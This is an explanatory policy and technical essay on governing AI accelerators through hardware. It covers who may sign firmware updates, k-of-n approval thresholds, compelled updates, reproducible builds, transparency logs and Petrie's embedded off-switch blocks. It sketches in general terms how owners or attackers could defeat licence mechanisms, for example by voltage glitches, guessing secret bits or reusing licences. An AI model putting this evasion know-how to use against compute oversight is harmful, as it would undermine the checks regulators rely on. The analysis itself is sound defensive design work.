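A manufacturer that would never misuse its key may still receive an order to use it. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used, but the phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. The Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* explains that Apple was to provide a software update that would let the FBI try every possible passcode by machine, not to decrypt the phone itself.

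The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would reject software without Apple's signature. *Apple Tells the Government to Think Different on Encryption* (2016) notes that the government based its demand partly on Apple's unique ability to "cryptographically sign code". Prosecutors later suggested in a court filing that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead.

The order required the software to contain the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. Apple opposed the order in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). In a passage that Gruber (2016) quotes, Apple called the software a backdoor and warned that in the wrong hands it could unlock any iPhone. The identifier would have stopped that file from running on other phones, but a later order could have required a version for another phone.

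American courts never settled the question. According to iClarified, a New York judge in a case about another iPhone rejected the government's argument, which relied on an eighteenth-century statute. The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help, and the government dropped its case in March 2016 before any appeals court had ruled.

A similar order could target a single Chinese data centre. Nvidia would sign firmware that ran only on the chips at that site, so inspectors elsewhere would never see it. The owner would have to install the file, but it would look like any other Nvidia release. A government could also help an owner cheat by ordering its own chipmaker to sign firmware that reports false workloads. Requiring signatures from several American firms would offer China little protection, because the US government could give orders to all of them.

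A manufacturer also can't easily prove that it has signed no such file. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a signature exists by producing it. Proving that a party did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains that party's private key.

### The argument over the Chip Security Act

Similar fears have arisen in the American debate about the Chip Security Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, written about the 2025 bills, warns that attackers could exploit a location mechanism to disable the chips, which American hospitals and infrastructure might depend on. The Senate bill also required two departments to study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function, which the centre saw as a step towards a kill switch.

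The centre compares this with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in it the following year, and industry never adopted it widely.

Supporters answer that a location check needs much less power than the Clipper chip had. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, ping software could not read a chip's data or slow its work, and companies would keep the location data unless they had evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund adds that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one.

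The fund also says that the chip's owner would control the software. That would reassure honest customers, but a smuggler who controlled the software could remove it. Somebody other than the owner would have to control the software for it to resist smugglers, and neither group discusses who would approve later versions. For a location check alone, supporters seem to have the better argument, because the first version doesn't need the power to stop a chip. Their assurances would be stronger if the law also limited what later updates could add.

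Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* agrees that neither the Act nor ping-based verification requires a backdoor. It suggests Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips and eventually turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

The bill has advanced despite these objections. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China.

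### A veto for the owner

If the chip requires the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's, nobody can change the firmware without the owner's consent. This is close to the position in Nvidia's 2025 post. Requiring both signatures protects the owner from a compelled update, provided the owner can tell that the update is harmful.

The veto also lets the owner refuse repairs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the result as a ratchet. Owners would accept only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten.

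An owner's veto, like voluntary updates, works much better if the mechanism only produces attestations, because the verifier can disregard them if the owner refuses a repair. Aarne and Petrie note that such a mechanism gives governments no new way to restrict anyone. Who authorises updates therefore matters less for a chip that can only report than for one that can also block its own use. It still matters somewhat, because a malicious update could leak data or falsify the reports.

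### How k-of-n approval works

Under k-of-n approval, an update is valid only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure for a guarantee processor in pseudocode:

1. The processor hashes the new firmware file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer in its list of authorised public keys. If the signer is not on the list, it moves on to the next signature.
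3. It also moves on if it has already counted that signer, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the hash and, if the signature is valid, counts the signer.
5. It accepts the file as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. With five signers, for example, new firmware could need four signatures, and changing a training limit within the range of 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations could need three.

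An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so updates that do this need the highest threshold. If three signers could approve an update that lowered every threshold to one, the four-signature rule would give no protection.

The k-of-n check must also be stored where no single party can replace it. If a boot ROM accepts anything Nvidia signs, and the check is in the firmware that loads next, Nvidia can sign a version without the check. Threshold cryptography is a partial solution for a boot ROM that checks only one signature. Each party holds a share of a single private key, and k of them have to cooperate to produce a signature. But if a manufacturer created the key before dividing it, the others cannot be sure it didn't keep a copy, so the parties would need to generate the key jointly before the chip was made.

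### Choosing the threshold

Suppose five states each hold one key. Each has a 5% chance of approving a malicious update, because someone has bribed or coerced its officials or stolen its key, and a 10% chance of refusing a sound repair. If the states behave independently and the rule requires three signatures, the chance that at least three would approve a malicious update is:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

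A repair fails if at least three states refuse to sign it:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.86%

The table repeats the calculation for every threshold. The last column assumes that a chip needs ten repairs during its life and that refusals are independent from one repair to the next.

| Signatures required | Chance of a malicious update | Chance that a given repair fails | Chance that at least one of ten repairs fails |
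|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% | 57% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 99.5% |

Requiring all five signatures makes a malicious update extremely unlikely, but at least one of the ten repairs would almost certainly fail to get every state's signature. Three signatures look like a reasonable compromise for repairs. Four may be better for new rules, since the existing rules stay in place if a change isn't approved.

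The assumption of independence fails for allied states, which share intelligence, buy the same equipment and put pressure on one another. In the extreme case, three of the five signers are allies who always act together, in effect one signer with three votes. Under a three-signature rule, the chance of a malicious update is then 5%, about 43 times the earlier figure, and the chance of a failed repair is 10%. A four-signature rule would require the allies to find a partner, which cuts the chance of a malicious update to about 0.5%, but about 11% of repairs would still fail. The choice of signers can therefore matter more than their number. Signing devices from a single supplier would create a similar problem, because one flaw could expose every key.

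Two rivals might prefer a simpler rule that requires both to sign. On the same assumptions, the chance of a malicious update is 0.25% and the chance of a failed repair is 19%. The 19% figure is probably too low, because refusals would not be random. A state that had found a way to exploit the flaw would have a strong reason to block the repair.

Adding a neutral third signer and requiring any two signatures would reduce failed repairs to 2.8%, but raise the chance of a malicious update to about 0.7%. Either rival could also then approve an update with the neutral signer over the other's objection. A state might accept that for minor repairs, but probably not for a rule that could stop its chips.

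### Approval by states

Aarne and Petrie start from a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign each update. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Unanimity makes it hard for any group to use the rules against a rival, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, to keep every chip up to date. The first versions might last only a month, since they are the most likely to contain bugs. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, could extend the current version. Otherwise a single state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock down unless the others met its demands.

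Extending the old version prevents a shutdown but does not repair its flaws. Suppose one of three approvers is secretly exploiting a flaw in version 12 and refuses to sign version 13, which would fix it. The other two can extend version 12 every three months, but this keeps the flaw in service. If they let version 12 expire, their own chips will stop, while the exploiting state may be able to keep its chips running. Aarne and Petrie warn that the mere possibility of such a situation could make an agreement with binding rules on every chip unacceptable to important states. They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

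Extensions can also be too easy to get. If one approver's signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version 13 and secretly extend version 12 for some of its own data centres. Attestation would reveal this on chips that reported in, but the state could claim to have lost the others in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that no approver could sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

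The main alternative is a vote in which states may hold different numbers of votes. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state needs four to block it alone. In general, if a change needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 to block it. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. If a state lacked enough votes, the others might slow down a type of chip that it mainly used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto in practice.

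Operating licences need separate rules because a state can switch a chip off by withholding one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. This protects well against political shutdowns but makes updates harder to force. If one friendly state keeps issuing licences valid for version 12, the chip never has to install version 13. A possible compromise is to let any one state renew a licence but require several to agree on the minimum firmware version that licences must specify.

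### Fast fixes, delays and emergency powers

A lower threshold for security fixes would make repairs quicker to approve. If rule changes need four of five signatures but fixes need only two, the chance that a fix fails to get enough signatures falls from about 8% to 0.05%. But if the chip cannot distinguish a fix from a rule change, an attacker could label a malicious update as a fix. The chance of a malicious update then rises from 0.003% to 2.3%, whatever the threshold for rule changes.

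A compulsory delay could protect owners from sudden changes. The chip might wait 30 days after receiving an update before running it, using its own clock so that signers could not backdate the file. This would give the target of a compelled update some time to examine it and object. Delaying a new rule usually does little harm, but delaying a security fix can do a lot, because attackers can compare the new file with the old one and find the flaw before the repair takes effect. A delay is therefore useful only if fixes can skip it, which again requires the chip to distinguish fixes from other updates.

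The parties could also make emergency approvals temporary. Suppose three signatures allow a fix for 30 days, after which it expires unless a fourth party has signed. On the earlier assumptions, and if no signer changes its mind, about 7% of the fixes approved this way would expire. The chip would then have to stop working or return to the old firmware, which has a flaw that attackers now know about. Rollback protection is supposed to prevent such a return.

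Expiry makes more sense for a temporary restriction. Three signers might ban very large training runs for 30 days while engineers wrote a patch. When the ban ended, the chip could return to its ordinary rules without reinstalling any flawed code. If a flaw affects only attestations, nobody needs to change the chip, because the verifier can reject attestations from the flawed version the same day.

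### Who decides that a change is only a fix?

People can disagree in good faith about what counts as a fix. In the earlier example, the firmware counted only 16-bit operations. A verifier would call an update that also counts 8-bit operations a fix, but an owner who had planned a lawful training run around the old count would call it a new limit.

Having signers vote on whether a change counts as a fix does not solve the problem. If three signatures are enough both to label a change a fix and to approve it, three signers can pass any rule by calling it a fix. If the label needs four signatures, every fix needs four as well, and the fast route is no easier to use than the ordinary one.

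A technical panel could advise the signers, but the signers would have to agree on its members. If its decisions were binding, the panel would hold the power that the thresholds were meant to divide.

A limit that the chip can check for itself is safer. Petrie and Aarne's agreed range for a number is one example, because the processor only has to compare the new value with two fixed ones. Code is much harder to check this way, since no program can determine in general what another will do. But the hardware could restrict which parts of the firmware the fast route can replace. Three signers might be allowed to repair the code that reads network messages, while memory protection kept that code from accessing the signing keys, the list of approvers and the licence check. They could still do some harm, for instance by blocking new licences. A fix to the licence check itself would have to go through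 the slower route, however urgent.

One of Aarne and Petrie's hardware designs might make a vote unnecessary in other cases. Two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. The blocs could agree that each may update its own processor alone. Either bloc could then fix a bug in its processor to match the other without asking permission. Adding a new rule would still require both blocs to update their processors.

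However, this would let either bloc stop the device by making its own processor give a different result. Petrie and Aarne warn of similar sabotage by a single compromised processor. The design also cannot detect a mistake in the shared specification. If the specification counts only 16-bit operations, both processors will produce the same wrong total, and both blocs will still have to approve the fix.

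## Can a device that all parties have inspected stay trusted after an update?

Before several states sign a firmware update, each needs to know what the new version does. They may have spent months inspecting the device, but their inspection covers only the version they examined. If the manufacturer changes one line, the firmware has a new hash, and nobody has yet checked the new file.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the flexHEG proposal, calls for a fully open-source design that rivals can audit. But a guarantee processor whose firmware expires every three months would run about 20 versions in five years, and the parties would have to inspect every one.

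A signature is no substitute for an inspection, because whoever signs a file may not know what is in it.

### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. In 2019 attackers broke into its build system, the computers that compile its source code. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers' malware waited until the build system started compiling Orion, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. The source code that SolarWinds' engineers worked on never contained the backdoor.

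SolarWinds signed the compiled files with its genuine key and released them as ordinary updates from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers, who used it to break further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye discovered the attack only in December, while investigating a break-in to its own network.

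Secure boot would not stop an update like this on an accelerator, because the signature and version number would both be genuine. An outside party can use four further checks.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open | Effect in the SolarWinds case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | What the code does, as far as reviewers understand it | Whether the released file came from that code | The source would have looked clean |
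| Reproducible build | The released file came from the published source | Whether the source is harmless | The files would not have matched |
| Public log | The manufacturer has openly listed this release | Whether the release is harmless | The log would have listed the malicious release |
| Attestation | Which file the chip is running, if its hardware and key are sound | What the file does | Customers would have confirmed that they had the official release |

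### Reading the source and rebuilding the file

Reviewers who inspected version 12 can compare its source code with version 13's and concentrate on the changed lines, but even a tiny change can be hard to judge. In 2003, someone secretly added two lines to a copy of the Linux operating system's source code. The lines looked like an error check, but they used one equals sign instead of two, which would have given an attacker full control of the machine. Developers noticed because the change had no matching record in the main archive.

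Flaws in published code can also go unnoticed for years, as the 18-year-old error in EDK II did. AI models found that error, so they may make it practical to review every release in full rather than only the changes.

The reviewers then have to check that the released file was built from the source code they read. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an industry foundation for open-source security, calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate a bit-for-bit identical file from the same source. Reviewers compile the firmware themselves and compare its hash with that of the manufacturer's file, leaving out the signature, which only the manufacturer can produce.

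Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may record the folder it worked in, so building the same source code in two different folders produces different files. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) lists other causes, including file permissions, language settings and the order in which parallel tasks finish. The developers of the programming language Go removed ten such causes before its compiler and related tools became fully reproducible in August 2023. Andrew Ayer has since independently verified more than 2,000 builds of these tools.

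Debian, a widely used version of Linux, shows that the method can work on a much larger scale. In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages that its test service cannot reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Reproducing the firmware for one accelerator should be easier than reproducing Debian's tens of thousands of packages, but only if the manufacturer publishes the source and the exact versions of its build tools.

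Rebuilding SolarWinds' Orion software on a clean computer would have exposed the backdoor in it. Customers could not do this because the source code was private. SolarWinds could have, and it later began building releases in separate environments and comparing the results.

Under k-of-n approval, each party could rebuild the firmware and sign only if the hashes matched. An attacker would then have to infect k build systems instead of one. The parties should obtain their compilers separately, because a shared compromised compiler could insert the same backdoor into every copy.

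### Public logs and secret versions

Rebuilding the firmware lets the parties check only the file they have, and a manufacturer might sign a second file and send it to just one data centre. A public log of approved releases makes such a file much harder to use.

Google keeps a log of firmware releases for the Pixel 6 and newer phones. *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that each entry contains the release's identifying name and a hash of the data that the phone uses to check its software at start-up. If a thief signed altered firmware with Google's stolen key, the signature would be valid, but a phone owner who searched the log would not find the firmware there. Google adds log entries in a separate process from signing, so the thief would also have to compromise that process to get the firmware listed.

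The log is a Merkle tree, the same kind of structure that LMS uses for its public values. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash is left. In a log with 1,024 entries, ten hashes are enough to prove that an entry is included. If Google later deleted or altered an entry, the log would no longer be consistent with root hashes that outsiders had saved. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, similar logs for website certificates have greatly reduced the number of certificates issued wrongly.

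Google has extended the idea to its Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". Google promises that anyone will be able to detect a one-off version of the software.

However, somebody has to check the log, and most phone owners never will. Apple made the check automatic in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that a server can read it only if its attestation matches a publicly logged release.

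A chip verifier could likewise reject attestations from unlogged firmware. To protect owners, the accelerator could refuse to install firmware without proof that it is in the log. A government that ordered a special version for one Chinese data centre would then have to list it publicly, where Chinese inspectors could ask what it was for.

This protection fails if the log's operator can show China one list and everyone else another. The parties would need to compare root hashes regularly, or each keep a full copy of the log.

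They would also need the files, since they can't tell from a hash what a program does. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant updates become available. With a similar delay for accelerators, a malicious release could run for an entire 90-day operating licence before outsiders could examine it. An agreement should therefore require publication before installation. Apple also publishes source code for only part of the security-critical software, so researchers must work out much of its behaviour from the machine instructions.

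### Attestation of closed firmware

Attestation connects these checks to a particular chip. For the H100, the result still depends heavily on trust in Nvidia, which supplies the reference values and, as Gu and colleagues found, runs the service the verifier uses to check for revoked certificates. A match with the reference values shows that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia released.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what that firmware does. Nvidia has published the source code of some parts of its driver and attestation tools, but most of the confidential-computing components are either inside the GPU or available only as binaries.

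Gu and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested a firewall meant to hide the H100's control registers from the host server. These registers are small memory locations that hold the chip's settings. The team read about 4.2 million positions with confidential computing on, and 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do, so the team could not tell whether the exposed values were dangerous and urged the company to explain them. Rival states would have the same trouble, and a firmware update could change whether the exposed values are dangerous.

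A powerful customer can get more openness. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and describes a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the host servers. This is encouraging for chip verification because the system uses current Nvidia hardware. But Apple alone approves the software, and a binary is much harder to inspect than source code.

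Even a review of the complete source code would not check the silicon. Baker and colleagues describe it as an open research problem to scan a chip's layout and confirm that it matches the published design.

### Repairing first and inspecting later

Attackers can exploit a known flaw while its patch is being inspected. American agencies face this problem under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules (hardware or software that encrypts and signs data). A laboratory tests a module, and a validation programme run by NIST and its Canadian partner certifies the tested version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) explains that a patched version does not inherit the certificate, which the old version keeps despite its flaw.

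NIST strongly recommends installing the patch anyway and having a laboratory test the new version quickly, but it leaves the decision to each organisation. Some customers insist on certified products, so waiting for certification can delay the repair. In conference slides about the earlier FIPS 140-2 standard, Deboyser complained that customers could not use a finished fix until it was certified, while the product remained vulnerable.

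The programme tries to match the amount of testing to the change. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve kinds of submission, including one for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. A laboratory that did not test the original must receive the source code of both versions, examine each modification and confirm that nothing else changed, even by accident. *zen or the art of fips certificate maintenance*, from the testing company atsec, explains that fixes for catalogued vulnerabilities got faster treatment and a fee waiver under the older standard. If more than 30% of the security-relevant material had changed, the vendor in effect needed a new validation.

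A shortage of staff can still delay validation. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in the programme's queue in late September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were working through it. They had issued seven validations in August and September. The programme hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. An inspectorate for AI chips would need enough reviewers on call to examine an urgent fix within days.

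Patching first makes sense for an agency that trusts its supplier, because the main danger in a rushed patch is an honest mistake. Rival states also have to consider sabotage. If the mechanism only produces attestations, a verifier could accept them provisionally and discard them if inspectors later found a problem in the patch. But the chip's owner can't take back a model that the patch has leaked, so before installing code that can read their data, owners would reasonably insist on inspecting it.

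### Equipment for nuclear inspections

Arms-control researchers have tried since the late 1980s to build a device that two rivals both trust. It would let an inspector confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead before the host country dismantles it. The warhead's radiation would identify it, but detailed measurements would also reveal its secret design. An information barrier solves this in principle by taking the measurements internally and displaying only "pass" or "fail".

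The host needs certification, meaning confidence that the device leaks no secrets. The inspector needs authentication, meaning confidence that the displayed result is true and that the host has not added a hidden switch. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) warns that a host who builds the machine and controls the inspection site can design one "that always gives you a green light".

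Checking the equipment after use would reassure the inspector, but the host may refuse because the device has handled secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that after about thirty years of research no system had satisfied both sides. Most designers aimed for simplicity but built complicated machines. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran Windows XP.

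Kütt and Glaser instead built their prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. A chip that small has little room for a hidden function. Its designers are also unlikely to have planted a backdoor against an inspection device that nobody would imagine for decades. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so inspectors can compare the chip with a well-understood design.

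### What the 1970s processor could do

The researchers connected the computer to a standard gamma-ray detector through two circuit boards of their own design. The device recorded 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate, and sorted them by energy into 12 groups. It then compared the counts with a template from a trusted reference object:

χ² = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)² / T<sub>i</sub>

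Here M<sub>i</sub> is the measured count in group i and T<sub>i</sub> is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in one group and the device measures 10,300, that group adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the total. A total above an agreed threshold means "fail".

The test used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. The device measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. The whole program took about 4,000 bytes.

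The experiment showed that the old processor was powerful enough, but not that two states would trust the complete device. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources rather than warheads and picked the threshold arbitrarily. The circuit boards contained newer parts, including a ready-made power supply. The researchers had no tested way to prove that a particular chip was an unaltered 6502, though they planned to try high-resolution X-ray imaging. A real system would also need to store its template securely, because the template contains secret information.

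An accelerator produces far too much data for a 6502 to inspect a training run, though the processor could perhaps check readings from a power meter. The prototype could take in at most about 20,000 one-byte readings a second, while an H100's connection to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes a second, more than six million times as much.

The small program is easier to imitate than the old chip. Inspectors could reread all 4,000 bytes after every change, but firmware of several hundred kilobytes would take them much longer. Designers of a guarantee processor could put the rules and the code that handles secrets in a similarly small program, behind the same memory protection that would confine fast security fixes. An update to the network code would then need a lighter inspection than an update to the rules, if the inspectors had confirmed that the memory protection keeps the two separate.

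## When is a mechanism that cannot be changed the better choice?

If a mechanism cannot be changed, inspectors never have to review a new version of it. They would still have to check that each chip contains the approved circuit, but they would avoid the 20 or so firmware reviews that quarterly updates would require over five years.

A fixed mechanism also has no update channel for an attacker to capture. A stolen firmware-signing key is useless against a circuit that loads no firmware, and a government gains nothing by ordering the manufacturer to sign a change that the chip cannot install. For the same reason, fixed hardware can make a promise more believable. If a state promises that a chip will never transmit its owner's data, a later government can break a promise that depends on firmware by issuing an update, but nobody can remotely add a transmitter to a chip that was built without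 one.

Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a fixed mechanism that is already in millions of laptops. When the user closes the lid, a sensor triggers simple logic that nobody can reprogram, which cuts off the microphone within about half a second. Apple designed the circuit to work even if an attacker controls the operating system and all the firmware. On sensors that need calibration, the factory permanently locks the sensitive settings.

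Fixed hardware suits this rule because the rule is simple and Apple will probably never want to change it. Few rules about AI training are that stable, but "run only with permission" may be one of them.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

James Petrie, who designed the firmware licences described earlier, applies the idea to whole accelerators in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block works independently:

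1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against the authoriser's public key and adds to its allowance.
4. It subtracts one for every operation it permits, and stops when it reaches zero.

Every block also does a small job that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If the block stops, the chip's calculations go wrong. An owner without licences would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting their work. A voltage glitch that bypasses a single signature check is no longer enough, especially if the blocks make their checks at random times.

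The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The factory prints the public key into the silicon, so nobody can later replace it, by accident or on purpose. The main type of block stores no secret, so an attacker could not steal a key by probing it.

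Ansari considers the redundancy a strength but points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor in its own enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker has to defeat only that processor.

Although the hardware is fixed, a regulator could change the licensing policy without altering any chip, for example by demanding new evidence before signing the next licence. This makes the design more adaptable than it looks, but it also leaves owners under outside control. Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks largely remove the single point of failure for physical attacks, but whoever holds the licensing key can still stop every chip.

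### Variety in place of repair

Since nobody can repair the blocks, Petrie proposes building several types into each chip, so that a flaw in one type does not unlock the others. Some could use different signature algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones. Others could replace the random number with a block identifier and a count of licences used, which would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory per block to cover five years of daily licences. Another type could share a secret AES key with the authoriser.

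One type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. To renew a licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authoriser must reply with the bits stored there. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. There are 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities, so trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year.

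That estimate overstates the protection if the attacker can request new positions after each guess. The attacker knows half the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit is right 75% of the time. All 50 are right in about one attempt in 1.8 million, which takes around 41 days on average at two seconds per attempt. Success gains the attacker only a month's licence for one block. A designer could easily restore the margin by using more bits, but would have to notice the problem before manufacture. This is the general difficulty with relying on varied mechanisms instead of repairable ones.

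### When the most common algorithm breaks

Suppose 7,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks check elliptic-curve signatures and the other 3,000 use AES keys or secret bits. Someone who breaks the elliptic curve can forge licences for the 7,000, but the other 3,000 still stop the chip, even if the break is secret. Engineers can replace an algorithm only once they know or suspect that it is weak, and the unconfirmed reports about 256-bit curves in December 2026 show that engineers may be among the last to know.

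However, the chip has permanently lost most of its protection against physical attack, because the owner now has to disable only 3,000 blocks instead of 10,000. An updatable design could regain full protection, as long as one secure algorithm remained to authenticate the update.

The designer also has fewer algorithms to choose from than for firmware. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, with every block licensed twice a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion licences, far more than an LMS key can sign, so LMS would not suit these blocks unless one signature could cover a great many of them.

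### When every block has the same error

If a circuit has a fault, 10,000 copies of it will all have the same fault. If the random-number generator sometimes repeated numbers, an owner could save old licences and reuse them on every block without opening the chip. Petrie suggests making several physical layouts from the main design, but they would all share any error in its logic.

Separate teams could design the different types of block, but even this gives less protection than it seems to. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written independently from one specification at two universities. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent.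 The experiment tested software, but chip designers who share a specification could well make related mistakes too.

The blocks may also share parts. Blocks that count licences need a high voltage to record each used licence in one-time memory, and several might get that voltage from the same circuit. An attacker who disabled that circuit could perhaps use one licence repeatedly.

An error can also stop a chip that has a valid licence. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would lose at least one block. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they have long done for other components. A logical error that stopped all the blocks would be far worse, since no update could get the chips working again.

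### When the licensing key is lost or stolen

If the authoriser loses the only copy of its private key, every chip that depends on it stops when its allowance runs out. Using several types of block makes this more likely, because the chip needs a licence for each type. If four types have separate keys or secrets, each with a 1% chance of permanent loss, the chance of losing at least one is 3.9%.

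A thief, by contrast, would need the keys for every type. Petrie also suggests dividing each key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. Because the keys are part of the silicon, each batch would probably need at least one different mask.

Splitting a key among several people makes it harder to steal, but if every share is required, losing one makes the key unusable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost theirs. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to hold the vote again, and changed the rule to require only two shares. The association could change the rule because it could rerun the election, but a regulator could not do the same for a million finished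 chips. Petrie's design therefore needs backups of every key in several places from the first day.

| What goes wrong | Fixed blocks of several types | Updatable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly breaks the main algorithm | The other types still stop the chip | The mechanism fails unless it also requires a second algorithm |
| Every copy has the same logical error | The error lasts as long as the chip | Engineers can correct it if it is in firmware |
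| A thief copies all the licensing keys | The thief can license those chips for good | An update can install new keys |
| The authoriser loses a licensing key | The chips stop permanently | An update can install a new key |
| A government takes over the signing of updates | Nothing happens, because there are no updates | The government can rewrite the rules |

Fixed blocks are the better choice if the parties worry more about someone capturing the update authority or secretly breaking the cryptography than about a design error, and if the rule can stay as simple as a licence check. They are a poor choice for anything that has to recognise a forbidden training run.

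### Permissions that no update can revoke

The flexHEG proposal includes a permanent "baseline ruleset" that protects owners rather than restraining them. It is a minimum set of permissions that a device falls back to when its firmware or operating licence expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Owners could always run sufficiently small computations, whatever the approvers decided later, so no authority could ban small models everywhere.

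*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes two ways to define what is always allowed. A device could confirm that it belongs to a small cluster with only a slow connection to the outside. Alternatively, authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place. If they signed workloads for most popular models, many chips could serve customers without a licence, and owners would need one only for development.

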